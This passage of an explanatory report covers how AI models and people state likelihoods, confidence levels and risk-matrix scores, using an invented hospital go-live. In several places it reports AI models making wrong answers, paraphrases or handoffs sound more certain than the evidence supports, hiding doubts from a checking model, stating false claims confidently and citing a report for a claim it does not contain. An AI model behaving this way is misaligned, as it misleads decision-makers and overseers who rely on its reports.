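Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the average value of the phrases in the answer. The penalty is large when a wrong answer contains a phrase with a high value. If a phrase always appeared alone and 70 of the 100 answers containing it were right, its best value would be 0.70. Another term pulls the values of similar phrases closer together, because many phrases are too rare to yield a stable value on their own.

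The fitted values for GPT-4o on science questions look alarming beside the human ones, which Duan and colleagues compiled from earlier research on people.

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o, fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

These fitted values are not reliable enough to use as a dictionary. "Very likely" has the same value as "because" and "typically", which suggests that the data were not sufficient to distinguish them. For GPT-3.5 on medical questions, the value was 0.997 for "likely" and 0.008 for "highly likely". Such values seem to come from too few examples.

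The case for fitting values to a model's record is stronger when the values are used together to separate right answers from wrong ones. When Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems with the human values, a randomly chosen right answer had a 41% chance of outscoring a wrong one, which is worse than a coin flip. With fitted values, the chance rose to about 60%. Increasing the number of training examples from 100 to 500 raised it from about 52% to 60%.

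An organisation could not reuse the fitted values as they are. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the accuracy of answers containing a given phrase varied greatly between question sets, even for GPT-4o. The questions are also exam-style with known answers, so the phrases express confidence in an answer, not the chance of a future event. To learn how often the risks that its assistant rates as "likely" actually occur, the hospital group would have to log the assistant's estimates and compare them with what happened.

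### Why the studies disagree

Tang and colleagues found a mismatch on most words, Petridis and colleagues found a close fit, and Duan and colleagues found that "very likely" could accompany answers that were mostly wrong. Differences in how the studies were designed explain much of the variation in their results.

| | Tang and colleagues | Petridis and colleagues | Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
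| Models | 5, the newest being GPT-4 and ERNIE-4 | 19, up to GPT-5.5 | 7, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Words | 17, including "we doubt" and "chances are slight" | 11, including "impossible" and "certain" | Whatever phrases the models used, prompted by a list |
| Task | Put a number on an event in a sentence | Put a number on a word by itself | Answer a question |
| Human benchmark | One survey of 123 people | Averages from 20 studies | Table of 115 phrases from earlier research |

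Duan and colleagues measured something different, so their results do not contradict either of the others. A model may give the usual human number for "very likely" when asked and still use the phrase in answers that are often wrong.

The other two studies' findings agree more than they first appear to. Both found that models give "likely" too high a number. Tang and colleagues counted the words with a statistically significant difference, whereas Petridis and colleagues put more weight on the order of the words and the overall shape of the scale. Three of the 11 words Petridis and colleagues used are also fixed points at 0, 50 and 100, which are hard to get wrong.

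Putting the words in sentences probably widened the gap. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found, according to Petridis and colleagues, that models give the same phrase a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they rate as true. One of Tang and colleagues' sentences was about a museum getting crowded on weekends, which is plausible whatever word goes with it. Their prompt also used the words "do you think" when asking for the event's probability, which invites the model to add its own view.

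Newer models may also account for some of the better fit, although GPT-4's results show that a more capable model does not always match people more closely. Neither study varied one factor at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. The sentence format is more realistic for a risk register, where "unlikely" always appears beside a description of the risk.

### One estimate, several readers

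Suppose an assistant estimates a 30% chance of a late go-live but reports it only as "unlikely". People read that word as about 20% on average, according to the table that Duan and colleagues compiled. A second assistant might read it as 25%, since the models in the study by Petridis and colleagues placed "unlikely" and "likely" about five points higher than people did. If a late go-live would cost £1m, the exposure is £0.3m using the first assistant's estimate, £0.2m using the average human reading and £0.25m using the second assistant's reading.

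The difference can grow when assistants also rewrite each other's text. In this invented chain, one assistant assesses the risk, another summarises the assessment and a third drafts the board paper. The readings again come from the table of human averages.

| Stage | Wording | Typical human reading | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment, from an estimate of 30% | "somewhat unlikely" | 31% | £0.31m |
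| Summary | "unlikely" | 20% | £0.20m |
| Board paper | "very unlikely" | 12% | £0.12m |

Each edit looks harmless, but together they cut the reported risk by more than half. The chance that the £2m contingency fund runs out appears to fall from 3–15% to about 1–6%.

Errors in the same direction add up. If every handoff lowers the estimate by 5 points, four handoffs lower it by 20. Independent errors that are equally likely to go up or down partly cancel. Their combined size typically grows with the square root of the number of handoffs, so four 5-point errors would typically leave the estimate about 10 points off.

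Experiments on rewriting suggest that the errors often do go in the same direction. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase or simplify sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then had another model judge whether the new version sounded more or less certain. The judge agreed with the human raters' consensus more closely than the average individual rater did. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

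Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase their own output repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. Most of the change in the scientific sentences came in the first round. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. When the models worked on whole radiology reports, only 2–5% of the matched statements changed in certainty, so the single-sentence results may overstate the problem for longer documents.

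When models rewrote findings as news, instructions to preserve the meaning and certainty and add nothing unsupported reduced the share of altered sentences from 64% to 42%. With these instructions, increases and decreases in certainty were roughly equal in number. That removes most of the drift in one direction, but does little to help the owner of a particular risk whose wording has changed.

Qualifications can also disappear. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), texts passed from one AI model to the next shrank from 195 words to about 50. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes an answer that reads as a confident comparison but may hide doubts about which founder to pick and how the exact dates compare. The model that checks the answer receives only the polished version.

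### State the number first and look up the word

A shared table stops the numbers from drifting as long as nobody changes the word. Under ICD 203, 30% is "unlikely". An assistant that converts the word back using the middle of the band gets 32.5%, which is still "unlikely". Every later assistant that uses the same method also gets 32.5%, so the error stays at 2.5 points.

Keeping the 30% is better still. The hospital group should have the assistant state the number first, then use a spreadsheet formula to look up the matching word in the group's own table. GPT-5.4 was good at choosing from a fixed list, but a formula makes no mistakes and costs nothing. The number should have its own field, which later assistants copy exactly.

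Some evidence weighs against relying on stated numbers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) studied 80 models and found that confidence inferred from a model's hedging language was better calibrated than the percentage the model stated. That result concerns whether an answer is correct, and someone still has to turn the hedging into a number before a finance director can use it. The finding is a good reason to check the assistant's numbers against outcomes, though it gives little support for sending the finance director only words.

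The same care is needed when a person supplies the word. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% when a human reader assumes 65%. If the programme director types that a £1m loss is "likely" and means 65%, an assistant that silently substitutes 80% adds £0.15m to the exposure. Kejriwal, quoted by Ballon, says the system should ask what the person means, or at least show how it has interpreted the word.

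## Confidence levels: rating the evidence behind an estimate

A 30% chance of a late go-live might come from the supplier's record at 20 other hospitals or from one manager's hunch. The number looks the same in the register either way. A confidence level shows the decision owner how strong the evidence behind an estimate is. It is usually low, moderate or high, and analysts report it separately from the odds.

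### How intelligence and climate reports rate evidence

US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies. They should give both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement. Confidence can depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts should also explain where the uncertainty comes from, such as old information or a gap in what they know, and name developments that would change how uncertain they are.

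A confidence level and a likelihood should not appear in the same sentence. If an analyst writes "We have high confidence that the supplier will probably be late", a reader can't tell whether "high confidence" strengthens "probably" or describes the evidence. Two sentences make this clear: "The supplier will probably be late. We have high confidence in this judgement because we have seen its records for 20 similar projects."

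The rule followed complaints from senior officials that the combined sentences were confusing, according to a critique from the National Intelligence University (2024) based on research up to 2019. Intelligence products seldom gave explicit confidence levels before the controversy over the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which used them without explanation. ICD 203 still doesn't define low, moderate or high confidence. The university found that agencies applied different criteria and that most products seemed to default to "moderate".

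The IPCC gives its authors more structure. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask them to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. The evidence rating covers the type, amount, quality and consistency of the data, models, theory and expert judgement. Authors then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. More evidence and closer agreement both raise the level, but no formula fixes the result. For the hospital group, the corners of the grid might look like this:

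| | Low agreement | High agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Limited evidence | Two managers guess, one at 10% and the other at 60% | Two managers both guess about 30% |
| Robust evidence | Records of 60 installations suggest 10%, a recent audit of the supplier suggests 60% | The records, the audit and three past customers all suggest about 30% |

Two managers who agree may have heard the same rumour, so agreement adds little when the evidence is limited.

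The IPCC's earlier guidance included a numerical confidence scale, and its working groups used that scale and the likelihood scale inconsistently. The 2010 guidance made confidence purely qualitative. Even so, *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, describes continuing criticism that authors apply the scales inconsistently and that the differences between them are unclear.

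### Other uses of the word "confidence"

Part of the confusion comes from the word itself, which has at least four meanings that could appear in a risk report.

| Expression | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | The evidence behind an estimate | "Low, because the only record comes from the supplier" |
| 95% confidence interval | A range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples | Six late installations out of 20 give about 15% to 52% for the supplier's long-run rate |
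| Confidence score | The chance that a model's own answer is right | 98% that the assistant counted the late installations correctly |
| "I'm 90% confident" | Usually the chance of an event | "I'm 90% confident we'll go live in March" |

Statisticians also call the 95% a "confidence level", which adds to the difficulty. Their interval allows only for chance variation in the sample. It would be just as narrow if the supplier had left its worst projects off the list, a weakness that a rating of the evidence should reveal.

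Everyday speech can also lead readers to mistake a confidence level for a probability. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, a commentary on a US intelligence estimate, gives the example of someone who is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl, meaning that a win is very likely. A finance director who uses the phrase this way could read "low confidence" beside a risk as "this probably won't happen".

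Two estimates can give the same probability but deserve different confidence ratings. The group can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, because people have flipped coins many times. Suppose the group orders ward computers from a new supplier with no track record. With no other evidence, the assistant puts the chance of late delivery at 50%, with low confidence.

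### Does a probability already include the evidence?

A probability should already reflect everything the forecaster knows. A forecaster with weak evidence should avoid figures close to 0% or 100%, so a separate confidence rating seems to count the weakness twice. The National Intelligence University similarly says that the factors that matter for a probability matter equally for the confidence level. It gives the example of a nonsensical forecast that "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow", followed by a statement of low confidence. An analyst with such poor evidence should not have written "almost certainly".

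If the group must decide today and cannot learn more, this argument is largely right. Suppose late computers would cost £100,000 and a backup order costs £45,000. With a 50% chance of late delivery, the expected loss is £50,000, so the backup order is cheaper on average. The calculation would be the same if the loss depended on a coin flip.

The two estimates respond very differently to new evidence, though. If every rate of lateness from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start, the chance that the next delivery is late is:

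(late deliveries + 1) ÷ (all deliveries + 2)

For the new supplier this is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. After three late deliveries out of three, it is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. For a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 flips, the formula also gives 50%, but three more heads raise the estimate to only 50.1%.

How far an estimate may move matters if the group can do some research before it decides. Suppose a few calls to the new supplier's other customers would change the 50% to either 20% or 80%, with equal chances. At 20%, the expected loss is £20,000 and the group would skip the backup order. At 80%, it would still pay £45,000 for the order. Its average cost after the calls is:

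½ × £20,000 + ½ × £45,000 = £32,500

Without the calls the group would spend £45,000, so they are worth up to £12,500. For the coin, research would be worth nothing.

Low confidence doesn't always justify more research. If the backup order cost only £10,000, the group would place it whether the estimate was 20% or 80%, so the calls would be worth nothing.

This reasoning also explains why the Sylvania forecast sounds absurd. Today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates that new evidence could lead to, so an estimate of 97% has at most a 6% chance of falling to 50% (6% × 50% + 94% × 100% = 97%). A near-certain estimate is unlikely to move far, but a small change in percentage points can multiply a rare risk. A 1% risk based on thin evidence might have a one-in-five chance of rising to 5%, which would raise the exposure on a £10m loss from £100,000 to £500,000. "Remote, with low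 confidence" is therefore a sensible entry in a risk register.

So the rating adds information, but it is crude. A rating of "low" doesn't show how far the estimate might move or what would move it. The finance director could make better use of "50% now, and probably 20% or 80% once we have called its customers".

### How well models score their own answers

An assistant will give a confidence score on request. Researchers have tested such scores mainly on questions with known answers, which is a reason for caution about using one as the rating.

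*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions, using an analysis plan registered in advance. The models' average confidence in their preferred answers was 88%, but only 79% of those answers were right.

One of the sets, LifeEval, was new. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model has to estimate their age at death and the chance that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the actual chance from US life tables. The models' confidence averaged 34.2% for the one-year range, where the actual chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

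Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Stated confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The overall gap of 9 points therefore depends on the mix of questions, and subtracting 9 points from every score would widen the gap on easy questions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports a similar dependence on difficulty in 12 models. Their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 20 to 63 points on hard tasks, and the gap ranged from −3 to 41 points on standard tasks.

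Models that reason at length before answering did much better on LifeEval than ordinary chat models.

| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average actual chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Correlation between the two | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Scores that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

Several of the chat models were also smaller or older, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* also found that reasoning reduced overconfidence. But *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025 often gave wrong answers a confidence score above 85%.

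Mei and colleagues also varied how much two of the models reasoned. On graduate-level science questions, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On obscure factual questions, it barely improved accuracy and made calibration worse. More reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned, and it seems to have reinforced the models' wrong guesses. These results are consistent with the benefit found elsewhere, because turning reasoning on is a different change from adding more.

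Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh session and asked it to find flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one case, the confidence score for a wrong date fell from 75% to 20%.

A model can also be well calibrated on average without its scores helping anyone find its mistakes. If it is right 90 times in 100 and always reports 90%, its calibration is perfect, but the ten wrong answers get the same score as the rest. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, using 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models with downloadable weights. Most models kept returning the same few high scores. In chat models the scores had no meaningful relationship with correctness, though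 some reasoning models did better. Asking each question ten times and counting how often the model gave the same answer was more reliable.

Some newer models rate their confidence much more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing. Brier scores also reward knowing more answers, so they don't measure self-knowledge alone.

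*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the test closest to the hospital group's work. Sánchez gave six models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, and the models had to find and link facts from several documents among irrelevant ones. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence score of at least 90%. Those scores averaged 98%, but only 81% of the answers were right. The gap was smaller for Fable 5, whose scores in the same range averaged 94%, with 89% of those answers right. The exact gaps are uncertain because the sample is small and the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong. But under every scoring method Sánchez tried, the models gave high confidence scores to a substantial number of wrong answers.

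### Why a confidence score can't fill the evidence column

A confidence level rates the evidence behind an estimate, which even a well-calibrated confidence score doesn't measure. One task in LifeEval is to guess a stranger's age at death to within a year. Nobody can do this reliably, so a good model should give its guess a score of around 10%, but the evidence for that 10% is excellent because it comes from national life tables. ConfidenceBench includes a question about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A model that has never seen the kiosk has no evidence and should report 25%. Both scores are low, but the confidence level should be high for the life-table estimate and low for the kiosk.

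A high score can be just as misleading. The assistant's 98% score for counting the late installations correctly would be the same even if the supplier had removed its failures from the list.

Giving the assistant a search tool does not solve this either. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's confidence with and without tools on questions it got wrong both ways. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence rose from 88% without search to 95% after it was trained to use search. On a set of mathematics problems, a tool for running code lowered the average from 97% to 87%. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because code gives clear feedback when something fails, while search results are noisy. Larger models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to treat an assistant's confidence as a measure of how good its sources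 are.

### Building the rating from the evidence

The assistant should report facts instead of a score, so that a person can rate the evidence. It should say which sources it found, whether they agree, how old they are and what it did not check. It can also make the estimate several times and report the spread.

Each statement needs its own source. Sánchez recommends "receipts", meaning links to a specific place in a document that someone else can open and check. An ordinary citation may point to a real document that does not support the claim. While helping to prepare the paper, Fable 5 produced accurate tables of results and three false claims about the study, all in the same confident tone. With a single source for the whole answer, a reader could not have told the accurate results from the false claims.

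Agreement between sources supports a higher confidence rating only if the sources are independent. Three web pages that copy one press release count as one source. Repeated runs of the same model are not separate evidence, because each run may rely on the same incomplete list. Widely varying results across runs are a reason to lower the rating, but similar results don't justify raising it. Using models from different companies helps less than it might seem, since Sánchez found that six models tended to fail on the same questions.

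Telling the assistant that it is wrong is a poor test of its evidence, since a changed answer may show only that it gave in. *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely prone to changing its answers when contradicted, even though it tended to give higher confidence scores to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

The hospital group's register entry contains two estimates, which need separate ratings. The details below are invented.

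| | 30% chance of a late go-live | Cost if late: £0.33m to £3.0m |
|---|---|---|
| Sources found | Supplier's list of 20 installations, six of them late; current project plan | Signed contract for the old system; finance department's staff costs |
| Agreement | The list suggests 30%, but the plan assumes no delay | Both support a similar monthly cost |
| Age | The list ends two years ago; the plan is a month old | Both date from this year |
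| Not checked | Whether the list is complete; what the other hospitals say | Whether the old system's contract can run past June |
| Spread over five runs | 20% to 45% | Median cost of £0.9m to £1.1m |
| Confidence level | Low | Moderate |

The group should set its criteria in advance so that "moderate" doesn't become the default. It could require two independent sources in close agreement for "high", and use "low" whenever an estimate depends on a single source with an interest in the answer, such as the supplier's list. A person should apply the criteria, because none of the studies above tested whether a model can rate the evidence behind a forecast.

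The rating can go in an extra column of the register, with the reasons in the risk detail record. In a report to the finance director, the assistant should state the likelihood and the rating in separate sentences: "The chance of a late go-live is 30%. Confidence in this estimate is low, because the only record of past delays comes from the supplier."

The next step is to call some of the hospitals on the list. Suppose the programme director thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the calls will lower the estimate from 30% to 20%, and a one-in-three chance that they will raise it to 50%. The average is still 30%, but the chance that the £2m contingency fund runs out, now 3–15%, would become 2–10% if the estimate fell or 5–25% if it rose. If the finance director would enlarge the fund at 5–25% but not at 3–15%, the calls are worth making before the budget meeting.

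## Likelihood and impact scores in a risk register

Many organisations would record the hospital group's late go-live as two scores from 1 to 5, instead of a 30% chance and a cost of about £1m. The scores come from a grid, or risk matrix, with likelihood bands along one side and impact bands along the other. Whoever fills in the register picks a band on each side, multiplies their numbers and looks up the colour of the result.

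The most common grid size is five rows by five columns, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, which summarises a 2014 paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel on grids in the oil and gas industry. Suppose the hospital group uses the grid below, in which a value on a boundary belongs to the higher band.

| Likelihood | 1: £0–1m | 2: £1–5m | 3: £5–20m | 4: £20–50m | 5: over £50m |
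|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: 80–100% | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4: 60–80% | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3: 40–60% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2: 20–40% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1: 0–20% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Scores up to 4 are green (acceptable), 5 to 12 are yellow (monitor, and reduce if possible) and 15 or more are red (unacceptable). The late go-live, with a likelihood of 30% and an impact of £1.0m, is in band 2 for both, so it scores 4 and is green. Many grids also label the likelihood bands with words such as "unlikely", which readers interpret differently.

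### Small risks that outscore large ones

Two other invented risks show what can go wrong.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training overruns | 21% | £1.1m | 2 × 2 = 4 | £0.23m |
| Ward computers fail after go-live | 19% | £4.9m | 1 × 2 = 2 | £0.93m |

The computer failure has half the score but four times the expected loss. A difference of two percentage points in probability doubles the likelihood score, while the difference between a £1.1m loss and a £4.9m loss doesn't change the impact score.

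*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that risk grids can rank risks in the wrong order. Typical grids may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. One reason is that very different risks share a cell. A 20% chance of losing £1m and a 39% chance of losing £4.9m both score 4 on the hospital group's grid, although their expected losses are £0.2m and £1.9m. The top impact band has no upper limit, so it can group losses that differ even more. On a grid that Thomas and colleagues describe, a loss of just over $20m scores the same as one of $50bn, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout.

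Cox also found that grids can lead to worse decisions than chance when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that the likelier problems tend to be cheaper. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post on Cox's results, explains why this pattern is common in projects. It takes only three risks to see the effect:

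| Likelihood | Impact | Expected loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | £0.60m | £0.15m | 2 |
| 19% | £0.95m | £0.18m | 1 |
| 8% | £1.50m | £0.12m | 2 |

The risk with the largest expected loss has the lowest score, so the group would deal with it last. If the group tackled the three risks in random order, that risk would come last only one time in three.

Scores are also a poor guide to spending. Cutting the likelihood of a £1.1m loss from 21% to 19% halves its score but reduces the expected loss by only £22,000. Cutting it from 39% to 21% reduces the expected loss by £198,000 but leaves the score unchanged.

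Thomas and colleagues looked at 30 oil-industry papers that promoted grids and showed one in use. In five of them, 1 was the worst score instead of the best. The direction of the numbering can reverse a ranking. On five-point scales where 5 is worst, a near-certain risk of a trivial loss scores 5 × 1 = 5 and a risk in the middle of both scales scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the middle risk ranks higher. With the numbering reversed, the products are still 5 and 9, but the lower score is now worse, so the trivial loss ranks higher.

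They also found that small changes to the band boundaries could greatly change the ranking. Moving the hospital group's first likelihood boundary from 20% to 15% or 25% would give the training overrun and the computer failure the same score. Most of the papers also used colours inconsistently, so some red cells stood for less risk than some yellow ones.

Multiplying likelihood and impact scores is misleading partly because the band numbers show only order. Impact band 4 starts at £20m and band 2 at £1m, yet the multiplication counts band 4 as twice band 2. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reviews such pitfalls and recommends replacing the bands with numerical ranges and probability distributions.

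### Why organisations keep using grids

Grids are quick to use, and they give everyone at a risk workshop the same scale. They can also cover harms that have no obvious price. For example, a hospital can decide once which injuries to patients belong in the same band as a £5m loss, and then score every risk accordingly.

Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented the criticisms, some practitioners replied that grids were good communication tools despite their flaws. Bratvold asked why keeping risk management simple should be the goal, and said that people who use grids are having "the wrong conversation".

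Experiments give only limited support to the argument that risk matrices communicate risk well. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments, with 2,699 people in total, which found that matrices were not always better than text at presenting risks. The researchers based their matrices on the UK's National Risk Register, where each likelihood band covers chances five times as high as the band below. People understood the matrices better when the axis labels also multiplied from one band to the next.

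With scales like these, adding the band numbers also ranks risks better than multiplying them. If every band on both axes is five times the one below, moving up one band on either axis multiplies the expected loss by five, so a higher sum means a higher typical expected loss. Likelihood 1 with impact 5 and likelihood 3 with impact 3 both add up to 6, and their typical expected losses are equal. Multiplying would give 5 and 9 and wrongly rank the second risk higher.

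A grid is good enough for sorting risks that are far apart. A 70% chance of losing £30m scores 16 and a 10% chance of losing £0.2m scores 1, which is enough for a committee choosing which ten of 100 risks to discuss. Wilkinson and David (2009), in *Back to Basics*, accept grids for ranking risks, but not for judging whether a single risk is tolerable. A finance director therefore can't use a green cell to decide whether a £2m contingency fund is enough. Even for ranking, the benefit is unproven, since Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that grids improve decisions.

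### What studies of AI-written registers have measured

*Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?* (Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 16 experts from Finnish construction companies in 2023. GPT-4 and the experts received the same invented project, the renovation of a Helsinki health centre that would stay partly open during the work. They had to list the risks, analyse the critical ones and say how they would control them. Other experts then scored the anonymous answers from 1 to 10, without knowing that an AI model had taken part.

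GPT-4 averaged 8.6 and the human experts 5.7, and no expert's average was higher than GPT-4's. The gap was widest for risk analysis, at 8.4 against 5.3. Reviewers praised GPT-4's breadth, but several found its answer generic, and one complained that it had missed the safety of people outside the site. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The design also favoured long, thorough answers over the short ones some experts gave, whether or not the answers listed the risks that mattered.

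*How generative AI supports novice project managers in creative reasoning* (Battistella, 2026) found a similar trade-off. Master's students in engineering management compiled a risk register for a real-world scenario, with random assignment to work with or without AI. Independent experts judged the AI-assisted teams' registers more structured and complete, especially in identifying and monitoring risks, but the teams without AI showed a better grasp of the context and the people involved. How well a team wrote its prompts also affected the quality of its work.

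Westergård tested an assistant on a live register with 58 entries, nine of which had no description. It proposed merging 30 entries into nine, deleting eight and adding six, which left 35. Staff rated the register on a five-point scale before and after these changes. The average rating rose from 3.0 to 4.3 for how up to date it was, and from 3.4 to 4.3 for coverage. Only eight people answered the first time and seven the second. Westergård also worked at the company, had built the assistant and was its main user. The assistant miscounted the risks and cited a report for a claim about customer relationships, a topic the report does not discuss.

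People, not the assistant, scored the likelihood and impact of each risk. In four examples of merged risks, the new scores were near the middle of the old ones. A middle score makes sense for duplicates, but not for separate causes of the same problem. If two independent causes each have a 20% chance of delaying the project, the chance that at least one delays it is 36%.

Marchetti and colleagues' reported accuracy of about 90% for converting registers was a competition score. An automated comparison with corrected reference registers made up 60% of the score, and experts' rankings of how closely the entries resembled those references made up the other 40%. A perfect conversion would preserve any badly judged likelihoods in the original register.

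The first three studies measured the quality of lists and text, and Marchetti and colleagues measured agreement with a reference. None of the four checked a likelihood against what later happened.

The risk ratings in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* can't be checked this way, because a rating of 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't correspond to any frequency. The models and the 50 professionals rated a business partner's mostly positive answers about its own security. The models' ratings may have been lower simply because they accepted those answers more readily.

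Probabilities are easier to check. *Scalable Delphi* compared estimates from panels of models with measured success rates on benchmarks and with experts' judgements. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates of the chance that someone would successfully develop malware with AI help were systematically higher than one human panel's, with an average difference of 12.8 percentage points. It still ranked the tasks in the same order as the panel, which is encouraging for using such estimates to rank risks. Likelihood scores based on them would be less reliable. If each score covers a 20-point band, a shift of 13 points changes the score about two times in three.

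Models have a better record on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on such questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. This is a good reason to expect a current assistant to give useful likelihoods. But a supplier's delay at one hospital generates much less public information than an election, and the register studies didn't test that kind of forecast.

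### Inherent and residual risk

Organisations often score each risk in a register twice, once for inherent risk, which is the risk if they take no action, and once for residual risk, which is what remains after their response. Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that people commonly use grids to re-score a risk to show that a control works.

A corporate register that Marchetti and colleagues converted gives "failure of IT systems" 5 for likelihood and 5 for impact if nobody acts, a score of 25. The current risk has a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4, a score of 12. The drop is an estimated benefit, not a measured one, because both scores are estimates. The 25 describes the organisation without its controls, which nobody has observed.

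The hospital group's £2m contingency fund wouldn't lower the likelihood or impact score for a late go-live, because it helps the group pay for a delay without making one less likely or less expensive. Suppose the programme director instead proposes a trial data transfer in December, and the assistant estimates that it would cut the chance of a late go-live from 30% to 15%. The exposure would fall from £0.3m to £0.15m and the score from 4 to 2.

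The 15% is a conditional forecast, meaning the chance of an event if a stated condition holds. Here, the condition is that the trial takes place. If the supplier has only a 60% chance of finding time for it, and the reason for skipping it doesn't affect the risk in any other way, the overall chance of a late go-live is:

60% × 15% + 40% × 30% = 21%

This likelihood is back in the 20–40% band, so the score is still 4. If the group entered 15% as the residual likelihood, it would be treating a planned control as certain.

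Records of past projects can also mislead. Suppose 10% of hospitals that ran a trial went live late, compared with 35% of those that didn't. The trials may have helped, or well-organised hospitals may have been more likely to run them. A residual score should reflect this hospital group's chance of going live late if it ran a trial, which may not be 10%. In Alexander's political example, a bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then continue afterwards, which doesn't show that the opposition's policies did any harm.

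### How well AI models answer conditional questions

About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, the experts Alexander spoke to thought the models were still behind the top human forecasters on conditional questions, but they expected gradual improvement.

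Conditional forecasts are hard to test because a project either has the control or doesn't, so nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using simulated worlds that can be replayed 1,000 times from the same point. It tested 24 models, mostly at the lowest reasoning setting available, so the results may understate what the models can do.

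In one test, models read a report on the strategy game FreeCiv and estimated the chances of later events. They then received one true fact about how the game continued and estimated again. When the fact clearly changed the true chance, the models moved their estimates in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new fact made their forecasts no more accurate.

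After they were given the fact, the models had an average squared error of 0.119, equivalent to a typical miss of about 34 percentage points. A simple baseline that left out the fact and used the rate of similar events in other games scored 0.064, or about 25 points, and no model beat it.

Most of the models' error, however, came from their first estimates rather than the conditional step. A forecaster who knew the true chance at the start and ignored the new fact would have scored only 0.015. The models' first estimates were poor partly because the report left out much of the state of the game.

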